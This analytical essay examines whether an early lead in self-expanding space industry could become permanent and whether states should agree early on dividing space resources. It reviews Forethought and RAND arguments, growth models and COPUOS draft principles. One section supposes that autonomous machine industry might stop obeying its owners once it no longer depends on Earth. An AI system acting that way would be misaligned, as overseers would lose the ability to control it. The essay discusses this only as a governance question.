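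States could reduce that risk with a clause, modelled on Article IV, stating that no installation, safety zone or period of operation would give anyone a better claim in a later allocation. Operators would then know from the start that they might have to share a ridge or leave it, and they would accept this more readily before they had built anything there. Such a clause would not be enough for ice, because an operator could use up the deposit without claiming any right to the site. States would also have to limit extraction, or charge for it, from the first tonne.

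## Whether an early lead in space could become permanent

Early users of geostationary orbit kept their positions because the rules protected them, and governments could have written different rules. The strong form of the third premise is that, even without such protection, one country or company could start so far ahead and grow so fast that it ended up with nearly everything worth having in the Solar System, and nobody could ever take it back or bargain for a share.

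Sunlight is the main resource at stake in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth, so the rest is worth far more than anything on the Moon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a grab for these resources to earlier periods when countries consolidated a temporary technological advantage by seizing land. It adds that the leader in space might come to dominate others without fighting them or even making them poorer.

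### The arguments for a permanent lead

One argument concerns a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, like the one that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined building from Mercury. Its supporters expect a contest of up to three rounds, first to control Earth using advanced AI, then for the Sun's energy, and then for other stars, with each round starting only if nobody wins the previous one. The owner of even a partial swarm could send the first ships to other stars, or stop anyone else from sending them. This argument assumes that collectors can supply the energy to build more collectors, that no rival starts soon afterwards, that rivals leave the swarm alone while it is small, and that its owner can turn energy into control.

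Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that economic growth may become superexponential after AGI, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. Output would pay for more AI and robots, which would raise output further. If bigger economies then grew faster than smaller ones, the leader could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. The leader or its trading bloc would have to start with more than half of world output and prevent others from copying its technology.

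Davidson's separate argument about space depends on weaker assumptions. If better technology gave the United States 90 per cent of world output, its share would fall once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. But if the United States had already taken 90 per cent of the Solar System's resources, better technology alone would not let the others catch up. A country could therefore make a temporary lead permanent even if it took resources only in proportion to its share of world output. Davidson leaves open whether it could take more than that.

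Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a leader in space might shut everyone else out. An actor first sets up a "totipotent" outpost beyond Earth, meaning one that can sustain itself and eventually do anything humanity on Earth could do. Moorhouse takes the term from the philosopher Toby Ord. The actor then makes it practically impossible for others to leave Earth. This can work only if the outpost is truly independent, the barrier lasts until the outpost is too strong to challenge, and other countries fail to stop the attempt.

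### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors land identical seed factories that double every T years, and one starts L years earlier. By the time the follower starts, the leader has doubled L/T times and is 2^(L/T) times as large. From then on they double together, so the ratio stays the same. If each takes material in proportion to its size until a shared pool runs out, the leader's share is

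2^(L/T) ÷ (1 + 2^(L/T))

A lead of two doublings makes the leader four times as large and gives it 80 per cent of the pool, while five doublings make it 32 times as large and give it 97 per cent. The formula assumes that the pool is much bigger than the two seeds, since a small pool might run out before the follower arrives.

| Head start | Leader's share if T is 6 months | If T is 1 year | If T is 2 years | If T is 5 years |
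|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 67% | 59% | 53% |
| 2 years | 94% | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 5 years | 99.9% | 97% | 85% | 67% |
| 10 years | More than 99.99% | 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

Leads of a few years are common in technology. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If industry in space doubled every year, a four-year lead would give the leader 94 per cent of the pool. That rate is the faster end of the one to two years that seemed reasonable for an industry that makes all its own parts. If industry in space doubled only every thirty years, as national economies have done in recent history, the same lead would give the leader 52 per cent.

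The follower can also make up lost time by starting with more seed factories. If the leader's industry doubles every year, a follower four years behind would need 16 seed factories instead of one to catch up, or 1,600 tonnes if each weighs 100 tonnes. A rich country with cheap rockets might manage that. A follower ten years behind would need more than 100,000 tonnes. The mass the follower must launch doubles each time the leader's industry does, so catching up gets steadily harder, but there is no particular day when it becomes impossible.

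A launch advantage works like a head start. In a November podcast from Forethought (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. If two actors began on the same day but one landed 99 times as much seed equipment, it would be 6.6 doublings ahead. Most rockets carry other cargo, so the real advantage would probably be smaller.

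### Leaders that grow faster and followers that copy

Equal doubling times are a simplifying assumption. Either side could grow faster, and in the long run a modest difference in growth rates can matter more than the original lead. Suppose the leader starts two years early and doubles every year, while the follower doubles every 15 months. The leader is four times as large when the follower starts, 16 times as large ten years later and 64 times as large after twenty years.

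Superexponential growth widens the gap even if both sides use the same technology. Davidson illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, the larger one has 86 per cent of their combined output when it has grown tenfold, and 98 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold. The equation reaches infinity in a finite time, so it can describe only a limited period of real growth.

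Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output and would lose such a race to a bloc of all other countries. But Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. He gives less weight to the objection that no country makes everything it needs. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would stay the same, and fast growth would soon restore the lost output.

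Davidson takes copying much more seriously. AI that can design a better robot still needs factories and workers to build it, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block those sales and accept lower income in the meantime. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. A bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or a small group that had seized power, might make that effort.

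A follower can erase much of a leader's head start in space by copying its design. For example, a leader might start four years early but take two years for each of its first two doublings, because it is still learning, and then double in size every year. A follower that copied the finished design would double every year from the beginning. The leader would then be only four times as large as the follower, instead of the 16 times it would have been without the slow start. If the follower improved the design enough to double every 0.8 years, it would catch up eight years after it started.

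In *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Davidson's question, a commenter replies that leaks would become rare once only AI systems held the important knowledge, since a rival couldn't place human spies among them. Even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Secrets would be easier to keep about a lunar factory than about most products, because its owner need never sell one for a rival to take apart. But rivals would know that the factory worked, and might have AI good enough to design their own.

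RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. It describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI disappears, but AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader keep its advantage. If the leader and its rivals grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share stays constant, which fits neither description. Even a small difference in growth rates would make that share grow or shrink over time.

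### How much is left to divide

The shares in the table apply when the pool runs out, but the pool stays nearly full for most of the time before that. Suppose it holds one billion tonnes, each side starts with a 100-tonne seed that doubles every year, and the leader starts five years before the follower. Fifteen years after the leader starts, it has about 3.3 million tonnes and the follower has about 100,000, and together they have taken only a third of one per cent of the pool. The pool runs out about eight years later, and half of it is still left one year before that.

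An agreement reached in year fifteen could therefore still divide almost all of the pool. The leader would be 32 times as large and would probably demand a share to match, but it would not yet possess that share. Because growth is exponential, delay is dangerous mainly in the last few doublings. Negotiators might underestimate the danger, because the pool would look almost untouched until shortly before it was gone.

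The kind of lead that matters also depends on the size of the resource. A few well-lit ridges at the lunar poles could all be occupied before self-expanding industry exists, so whoever lands first has the advantage there. An industry that already used as much sunlight as reaches Earth would need about 31 more doublings to use the Sun's whole output. Arriving first would not be enough to secure that output, because the leader would have to keep growing and stay ahead for decades, even if its industry doubled every year.

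Unlike mining ice, collecting sunlight today leaves just as much for tomorrow. A late treaty could therefore reassign or tax the next year's energy, even if one actor had built every collector. That actor could keep control of the energy only if it had the power to refuse the treaty's terms.

Second place might also be comfortable. With 3 per cent of the Sun's output, the follower would have more than 60 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. People who care mainly about living standards could accept that outcome. But the leader, with 32 times as much energy, could threaten the follower or take its share by force.

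### Shutting rivals out

Moorhouse studied whether a leader could block departures from Earth by filling the orbits around it with debris. He thinks this would probably fail. Debris from accidental collisions could make satellites far more expensive to operate, but would add little to the cost of leaving Earth, since a rocket crosses the crowded orbits in minutes. Debris released deliberately could be worse, but better shielding would protect rockets, and other countries would probably detect and resist the attempt.

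Rivals could also launch their own craft while launches were still possible. These craft would not have to be self-sustaining, because they would only need to delay or stop the leader's outpost. Moorhouse also doubts that the leader would have a motive to send an outpost first, since an actor strong enough to defeat the rest of the world on Earth could take control there directly. A base on the Moon would be harder for others to attack, but he considers it a much less practical place from which to block launches.

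This is a rough research note by its own description, and it examines one method in detail. In a shorter summary, Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse says that much better ways of denying launches may exist and that armed forces have very likely thought about them. He also leaves open how long a head start would have to be. The work is good evidence against one way of blocking access to space, but it cannot rule out the others.

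Territory might be easier to defend around other stars than on the Moon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems are easier to defend than to attack and that nobody can overtake a ship travelling near the speed of light, so whoever arrived first could keep control. An attacker's information would also be years old, because light from the target takes that long to arrive. But the Moon is a few days from Earth by rocket and little more than a second away by radio, so a leader there would have to defend its factories against neighbours.

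Whoever first reached the best orbits around the Sun would not automatically keep the advantage. Solar collectors close to the Sun cast shadows on those farther out, so a latecomer could build inside the leader's swarm and take some of its light. Both sides might keep moving inward until their equipment overheated. Collectors that tolerate more heat could then matter more than an early start.

### How rivals on Earth might respond

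Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his analysis. That is reasonable for an economics paper, but it excludes the most obvious response to a rival that is about to become unbeatable. The Forethought podcast covers ways rivals might fight back if the United States tried to lock them out of space, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Davidson and Parrack also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break it but hold back from using that capability.

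Rivals would do best to act early. In the example above, the leader's industry weighs about 3,200 tonnes after five years and probably still needs some parts from Earth, so an embargo could hurt it. If rivals waited until the swarm was visibly dominant, its owner would have far more energy than they had. Secrecy could delay their response, but a programme large enough to develop, test and launch self-expanding factories would be hard to hide from other governments.

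The threat of conflict gives the leader a reason to share. Suppose it expects 97 per cent of the pool if the race stays peaceful and nothing if war breaks out. On average, it does better by accepting a guaranteed 80 per cent whenever the chance of war exceeds about 18 per cent. A leader that cared only about its power relative to others might still gamble, but one that wanted energy for its own purposes would lose little by agreeing, since 80 per cent of the Sun's output is enormous.

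Davidson suggests that a leading country might persuade others to let it take the resources in space by credibly committing not to infringe their sovereignty. Other countries would find this promise harder to rely on than an early division of the resources, because it would have to hold after the leader had grown many times larger than they were. Before giving up the chance to interfere, they would probably want installations of their own or some control over the leader's machines.

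### Whether the machines would keep obeying

A permanent lead for one country also requires its machines to keep working for that country. A machine-run industry in space may depend on Earth during most of its build-up, as *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* predicts. During that time, the owner can punish disobedience by withholding parts.

Full closure would protect the leader from foreign embargoes, but it would also remove that control, because the leader could no longer embargo the machines. An owner who wanted both independence from other countries and lasting control over the industry would need AI that stayed obedient without any material reason to. That obedience would have to last through dozens of doublings, while the machines redesigned their equipment and perhaps their software.

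Rivals might also hack the leader's working machines and take over its head start. If a company owned the industry, its government might seize it, and a coup could replace the government itself. In each case the lead might last, but the country or company that began with it might not keep it.

### Whether growth on Earth would decide first

Critics of the argument about solar collectors object that the contest might be decided before it reached space. Anyone able to build self-expanding industry on the Moon could build it more easily on Earth. Every country with the technology would expand as fast as it could to avoid giving a rival a year's start. If growth were also superexponential, one country might dominate the world using industry on Earth alone.

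The difference in size between the American economy and a lunar industry supports this objection. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, a lunar industry of 40,000 tonnes uses about a hundred-thousandth as much energy as the United States. If both doubled every year, that ratio would stay the same. The lunar industry would catch up only if it grew faster or if growth on Earth slowed.

Growth on Earth would eventually have to slow. Humanity now uses about one part in 9,000 of the energy that reaches the planet as sunlight, so after about 13 doublings it would use as much as the sunlight provides. Waste heat, public opposition or a shortage of land could stop expansion well before that. Supporters of the argument about space reply that a weaker country could stop competing on Earth, put its effort into space early and overtake the leader when Earth became crowded. The Forethought podcast discusses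 a version of this, in which an American lead in space offsets a Chinese lead on Earth.

That strategy is possible, but it would work only if the stronger country waited a long time to respond. The leader on Earth would have more factories, more rockets and probably better AI, and could enter space as soon as it saw a rival's industry growing there. Growth on Earth therefore looks more likely to decide who leads, though expansion into space might determine whether that lead lasts. In Davidson's example, a country takes 90 per cent of new resources while it has 90 per cent of world output.

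The same reasoning makes it hard for a single company to win permanently. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of equipment, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would have to double its equipment every month to overtake the world in nine months, before competitors catch up in AI. If it doubled its equipment once a year, it would need almost nine years. Davidson first thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely, but later called it more plausible if a rapid burst of software progress had already improved the company's AI.

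### What the strong claim needs besides a head start

A lead of several doublings could give one actor most of a finite resource. To keep it for good, the actor would also have to stop rivals from copying its technology or landing bigger seeds, avoid a war or a forced bargain while its industry was still vulnerable, keep control of machines that could run without it, and hold off any later challenge. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent, because a large enough lead in AI would help with secrecy, defence and control. The claim that an early lead could become permanent is therefore most plausible for a country that already dominates AI and industry on Earth, and weak for one that only reaches the Moon or the asteroids a few years early.

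## Whether to agree early or wait

RAND's commentary *Governance in Space* (2022) suggested that spacefaring nations could agree in more detail on who will benefit from mining, and how, before it begins. Even if the use of space could outpace the law, this is good advice only if early rules would be better than whatever states would otherwise end up with.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, used the term "dilemma of control" for the problem that a technology is easiest to steer early in its development, when nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, too much of the economy depends on it, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not foresee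 the air pollution.

Space mining is still at the 1908 stage. It has no operators to compensate or workforce to protect, but nobody knows which resources will matter or what the machines will look like.

The dilemma is often milder than it sounds. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, notes that new technologies can cause harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits exhaust with familiar chemistry. Regulators have also brought many technologies under control late, as they did with millions of polluting cars. Parson counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

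Some effects of lunar mining are familiar and don't depend on the machines used. A miner who takes ice leaves less for others, and a tall solar array casts a shadow. States can write rules about depletion and obstruction without knowing how the drill will work. They have much less basis for setting prices or royalties, which depend on how companies and governments respond to the technology. Parson finds risks that depend on such responses among the hardest to manage.

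### The case for waiting

Governments have been badly wrong about which resources were about to become valuable. Rabitz (2023), in *Space Resources and the Politics of International Regime Formation*, notes that in the 1980s governments widely expected seabed mining to begin soon. The Law of the Sea Convention capped nickel production by an industry that still doesn't exist, and states dropped the cap in 1994. Nobody has proved that Antarctica holds the abundant minerals people have imagined there for decades. In space, the first companies to pursue asteroid mining all failed. Negotiators who met in 2027 might make the same mistake, spending years on the price of helium-3 and overlooking sunlight.

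Early rules could also deter useful investment. Suppose a lunar mine sells $100 million of water a year and spends $92 million producing it. A levy of 10 per cent of revenue would turn its $8 million profit into a $2 million loss, so nobody would build it. A levy of half the profit would leave the company $4 million. Negotiators who don't know what mining will cost can't tell how much investment a given levy would deter. But having no rules deters investors too, as seabed contractors have complained, so the risk to investment is an argument against rigid or vague rules more than against early ones.

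The most serious danger is that a bad allocation rule could become locked in, because whoever gains from it will resist changing it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how the Russian government in the 1990s gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with enormous wealth. A treaty that gave every country an equal, tradable share of lunar sites could have a similar result if poor governments sold their shares before anyone knew what the sites were worth.

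### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

The main argument for acting early is that countries may accept terms now that the eventual winner would refuse later. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, describes such negotiators as behind a "veil of uncertainty", because they can't easily predict how a rule will affect them over time. They still know who they are, unlike people behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who choose rules without knowing their own place in society.

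The Antarctic Treaty states tried to use this kind of uncertainty when they opened talks on mining in the 1980s. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, part of an American government study, lists among their reasons the belief that agreement was much likelier before anyone made a major discovery. Rabitz quotes an observer who expected a commercial find to make negotiations "immeasurably more difficult". In the seabed talks, by contrast, governments fought harder over the gains because they wrongly believed mining was close. Bargaining therefore seems to depend more on what negotiators believe about the future than on what later happens. The Antarctic evidence is mixed, though, because the states agreed on a convention but then abandoned it.

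A small example shows why timing could matter. Suppose two countries expect to compete for resources worth 100 units. Without a deal, the winner will take 90 and the loser 10, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 50 on average, the same as from an equal split, so a country that cared only about the average would be indifferent between competing and agreeing to split the resources equally.

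Most governments would probably rather avoid the risk of ending up with 10. A simple way to represent this is to value each amount at its square root, so that every extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. The gamble is then worth

½√90 + ½√10 ≈ 6.32

which is also the value of a guaranteed 40 units, because √40 ≈ 6.32. Both countries therefore prefer a guaranteed 50 to the gamble.

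Now suppose A learns that it will win. It expects 90 units and has no reason to accept 50, while B expects 10 and would gladly take 50. A would reject the even split well before it is certain of winning, as the table shows.

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Units left to share | Do both accept 50/50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| 60% | 48 | 32 | 19 | Yes |
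| 75% | 63 | 23 | 15 | Only B |
| 90% | 78 | 14 | 7 | Only B |
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 0 | Only B |

A stops accepting an even split once its chance of winning passes about 62 per cent. Less equal deals are still possible after that, but the gains from them shrink as that chance rises.

The example assumes that A and B agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would demand about 58 units, and there would not be enough to satisfy both. Waiting could then make a deal possible if events brought their estimates closer together.

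### Forethought's argument for early deals

Forethought argues that some agreements should not wait until after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological progress enormously, because they depend on shared ignorance, just as a house can be insured against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Many people think that lasting agreements should wait, because everyone would understand the world better by then.

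Its main example has the same structure as the one above, but with higher stakes. The United States and China each have an even chance of gaining enough power to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On these assumptions, the gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each of them 5,000.

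Both countries would accept an even split until one had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. The joint gain from a deal is 98 per cent of all the resources at even odds, but it falls to 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning and to 9 per cent when that chance is 99 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance, the stronger side would demand about 91 per cent of the resources, while the weaker side would settle for about 0.01 per cent.

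The limit is 92 per cent here, compared with 62 per cent in the smaller example, because the loser here is left with almost nothing and both sides fear that outcome more. How long an even split stays acceptable depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk, which nobody can measure well. A government that cared mainly about beating its rival might prefer the gamble even with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

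Forethought also argues that waiting reduces the average gain from a deal, even if one side is already ahead. Neither side can expect its estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted the estimate. But the gain from a deal shrinks faster when the odds move further from even than it grows when they move closer. In the table above, suppose A's chance is 75 per cent today and is equally likely to be 60 or 90 per cent next year. The gain is 15 units today, but next year it will be 19 or 7, an average of about 13. The leader might still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now, and both will still be better off.

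The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the value of the resources is already known and that the two sides learn only about who will win. If they also learned by waiting which resources were valuable, or how to share them with less waste, that knowledge could be worth more than the 2 units lost. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest for a simple division between rivals and weaker for detailed mining rules.

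The paper also considers deals between individuals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if space resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, and both outcomes are equally likely. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case, and she promises him 8 in the bad one. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob values the 8 units he would gain in the bad case more than the 30 he would give up in the good one. People could make similar bets on moral questions, so that those who care most about a moral theory would have more resources if it proved correct.

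Such contracts would be easiest to enforce if governments later auctioned space resources, because people could set aside money now to spend at the auction. If governments instead handed out shares to citizens, the parties would have to promise income they don't yet have, and courts often refuse to enforce such promises.

### Keeping the bargain once the odds are clear

A deal that two countries make before they know which of them is stronger has to hold after they find out. To keep the deal in the small example, A would have to give up 40 units that it could take.

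Forethought suggests the two powers could grow in step, with each watching the other and retaliating against small breaches. This works if growth is easy to observe and no single breach can be decisive. Arms control has worked in a similar way, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep each side vulnerable to the other. More speculative proposals include AI systems that would punish their own government for cheating, and a jointly built military force under AI control. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

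Growing in step is the most credible of these ideas because governments have some experience with it, but self-expanding industry would make it much harder to sustain. If factories doubled every year, a country that hid its growth for two years could have four times as much industry as its rival by the time anyone noticed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more modest reason to start early. Institutions may have very little time to decide once technology speeds up. The paper cites Robert F. Kennedy's view that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Governments can prepare legal frameworks for property in space now, even if they don't sign anything yet.

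### Who the agreement would bind

Early agreements might also be unwise. Forethought compares the people making them to children, whom the law stops from signing long employment contracts because they may not understand what they are giving up. People who later see that they reasoned poorly might have a valid complaint, unlike those who lost a fair bet. The paper suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their future claim, and letting a judge or a future AI model cancel deals that were clearly unreasonable at the time. These safeguards would be hard to apply to treaties, because an unlucky country would have an incentive to claim that it had reasoned poorly, and no court could make both sides accept a ruling.

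Later generations have a stronger complaint, because they never agreed to anything. A government that signed a division of the Solar System in 2030 would be deciding for people born in 2130. But those people would have no more say if states waited and the first miners used up the ice. Their complaint is a better reason to choose arrangements that later people can change than to wait.

Countries outside the deal could object too. Forethought's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. But an even split between the United States and China would leave nothing for any other country, although the Outer Space Treaty says that using space should benefit all of them. Most countries have almost no chance of winning a race for space, so by the logic of the example, bargaining would get them almost nothing. The argument from uncertainty therefore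 gives the two leading powers a good reason to make a deal, but little reason to share with everyone else.

Rabitz is pessimistic about wider sharing for related reasons. Operators would lose whatever they had to share, no spacefaring country seems willing to lead, and poorer countries have no obvious concessions to offer in return. Rabitz still expects a global agreement to be considerably easier to reach while the commercial stakes are small.

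### Agreements that preserve options

Many of these problems seem to disappear if an early agreement covers only how to avoid irreversible steps and leaves the final shares open. States could suspend an activity while they negotiate (a standstill), or give the agreement a review or expiry date. This fits Parson's advice that controls adopted under deep uncertainty should be easy to tighten, loosen or redirect as people learn more.

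But leaving the shares open gives up the main benefit of bargaining early. By the time A and B discussed shares, they might know who was winning, and they would then no longer be able to agree on a 50/50 split.

A guaranteed minimum would preserve much of that benefit. Suppose A and B agree now that the loser will get at least 25 units, and leave everything else open. Even if the winner then takes the other 75, an even chance of winning or losing is worth as much to each side as a certain 46.7 units, compared with 40 without a deal and 50 with an even split. The minimum provides about two-thirds of the gain from an even split. It would also be easier to honor, because the winner would have to give up 15 units instead of 40.

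Stopping all extraction, including pilot plants, would prevent anyone from gaining the knowledge that negotiators were waiting for, so a standstill would have to allow prospecting and small tests. It would also help whoever was behind, so the leader would probably want something in return.

### When a temporary rule becomes permanent

Some temporary rules do end. In the 1970s, scientists paused certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and resumed with stricter laboratory safety measures. As Parson explains, the researchers were a small, close-knit group, and public funders could enforce the decision. They also had a specific question to answer. A pause on seabed mining would lack most of these advantages. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Seabed Mining and the Fracturing of Ocean Governance* warns that an indefinite pause could push countries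 to mine on their own, especially if it had no timeline or criteria for ending.

A review date and an expiry date have opposite effects if states can't agree. After a failed review the old rule continues, so any state that likes it can block change. The Antarctic Treaty, which has no end date, allowed any voting member to call a review conference from 1991, but none was held that year. When a rule expires, the countries that want to keep it need everyone's agreement. Forethought suggests an initial deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, but warns that whoever is stronger at the end will demand better terms, and that both sides may race to be in that position.

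Parts of a rule can also expire separately. The American seabed mining law's revenue-sharing tax expired but its permit system remained, so companies could still get permits without paying the tax.

Fast growth makes a fixed term of years especially unreliable. An industry that doubled every two years would be about a thousand times larger at the end of a 20-year agreement, and one that doubled every year would be about a million times larger. Its owners would have built almost everything they had during the supposedly temporary period, and they would fight to keep the rules under which they had built it. States could instead hold a review each time total extraction grew tenfold. With yearly doubling, reviews would come about every 3.3 years, and states have never agreed on shares of a new resource that quickly. The rules in force during negotiations would then matter more than the review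 date.

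## Principles, coalitions and national laws that already exist or are being drafted

States are already acting without a new treaty. The UN space committee is drafting principles on space resources, two rival groups of countries are planning lunar bases under their own rules, and several parliaments have given companies the right to own what they extract. The coalitions and national laws took between a few months and four years to establish, because no objecting state could block them.

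### Six years for a set of principles

In 2021, COPUOS, the UN's space committee, agreed the mandate for a working group on space resources. The group had to collect information, study existing law, consider whether further rules would help, and draft "initial recommended principles". It could also recommend later work, including on benefit-sharing. *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page from UNOOSA, the committee's secretariat, sets out a five-year plan that devoted 2023 and 2024 mostly to gathering views and holding a conference. The group is due to finish the principles in 2027. COPUOS would then have to accept them by consensus, and the General Assembly might adopt them as a resolution.

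States chose experts to discuss the subject in 2024, and Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) concluded from their meetings that a "grand bargain" that would support private companies while protecting essential public policies was still possible. The first draft followed in March 2025. After several revisions, the group's chair, the Australian law professor Steven Freeland, prepared a consolidated draft, which the group published around its meeting on 24 September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) explains that this draft selects, combines or removes the alternatives in earlier versions, and that states can still change it.

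That meeting was the first of up to six before the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2027. Freeland told delegates in April that the group is aiming for consensus in 2027, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Two of the group's online meetings in 2025 were scheduled for 90 minutes each. Six meetings of that length would give delegates nine hours to settle their differences, plus any time they get at the session.

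*UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (Jardine, 2025) reports that a cash crisis at the UN had also forced the secretariat to cut back to core events. At the April 2026 session, Russia regretted the trend towards shorter sessions, and the Maldives warned that the crisis could not become "the standing explanation for work that does not advance".

Soft law is not necessarily quicker than a binding treaty when everyone has to agree to it. If the group keeps to its schedule, the non-binding principles will have taken six years from the mandate. The committee's 21 voluntary guidelines on keeping space activities sustainable took about nine years, from 2010 to 2019. The Outer Space Treaty, which is binding, entered into force less than sixteen months after the American and Soviet drafts of June 1966.

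### Where the drafts agree and where they don't

The 2025 drafts show the disputes most clearly because they separate the clauses that delegates broadly accepted from those they did not. The September 2026 draft has replaced their wording, so they are a better guide to what states want than to the final text.

The agreed part of COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) contains ten principles. They repeat the ban on national appropriation and add that nothing in them authorises it. Delegates could not agree on a further clause stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", wording that the Artemis Accords also use. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) noted that there was still no common understanding on the clause in October 2025.

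Even with that clause, extraction that is not "inherently" appropriation might still be appropriation in a particular case, such as when a company digs up an entire small asteroid. The draft lists who owns extracted material, and how they could sell it, among the subjects that states might take up later.

On interference, states would have to give due regard to the interests of others, including countries that cannot yet operate in space but may want to. They would refrain from intentional acts that could cause harmful interference, and a state that feared interference could request consultations. Delegates did not agree that a state planning an activity should first consult those it might harm. This is odd, because Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already requires such consultation. The principles would leave that duty in force, but states reluctant to repeat a binding duty in a voluntary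 text may also be reluctant to apply it.

Safety zones were also in dispute. The proposed clause would allow temporary zones where necessary for safety and to avoid interference, but it leaves their size and duration to be decided later. Italy told the subcommittee in April 2026 that it might be useful to work out the practical details so that the zones stay consistent with free access.

The environmental principle is more demanding. States would have to avoid contaminating celestial bodies, minimise debris, and restore each site to its original condition "to the greatest extent practicable". Ice burned as fuel cannot be put back, so for some mines restoration could mean little more than removing the equipment. Proposals to protect sites of scientific or cultural importance, and to avoid depleting local resources, had not won general support.

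A state would report the nature, locations and results of its activities while conducting them. The disputed alternative would require it to report beforehand. The timing matters to latecomers because a state that learns of a mine only once it is running has lost its best chance to object to the location.

Benefit-sharing divides states most clearly. The agreed part refers to the benefit of all humankind but creates no fund or formula, and the disputed part only lists "equitable sharing" among possible subjects for future rules. In April 2026 India, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, insisted that they must not be excluded from the benefits. The United States replied that it was "counterproductive" to discuss sharing resources nobody had yet extracted on a large scale, according to a United Nations transcript. It argued that surveys and trial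 missions have to come first. Waiting is reasonable for royalty rates, which depend on costs, but once large-scale extraction has begun, those in the lead will have much less reason to share.

Some governments want far more than the agreed part of the draft principles offers, and others want less. The July 2025 version of Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* includes one member's proposal that states consider an international body to ensure compliance. Another proposal calls for technology transfer, joint missions and UN mechanisms for sharing benefits. A third would recast the text as voluntary measures that give investors predictability. A bracketed sentence in the draft states that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations, and delegates were still choosing between "shall" and "should".

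### Three texts from outside the committee

Groups that chose their own members have moved faster and have produced three texts. The oldest is the Building Blocks, a proposed outline for an international framework. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society wrote it in the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group. The other two are the Artemis Accords and the partnership terms for the International Lunar Research Station, a base that China and Russia plan to build near the lunar south pole.

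| | Hague Building Blocks | Artemis Accords | International Lunar Research Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting time | Almost four years, from 2016 to November 2019 | Five months, from NASA's announcement in May 2020 to the first signatures in October | Three months, from the founding memorandum in March 2021 to the partnership guide in June |
| Extracted material | National law or international agreements can grant ownership, which other states should recognise | Extraction is not inherently national appropriation | No detailed public rule |
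| Sites | Priority rights with a maximum area and duration, recorded in an international register | Safety zones, with no fixed limit on size or duration | No detailed public rule |
| Sharing | Encouraged, with no compulsory payments | Scientific data and information, with no payments | Depends on what each partner contributes |
| Absent powers | No government is bound by it | China and Russia | United States, Japan, India and the main western European space powers |

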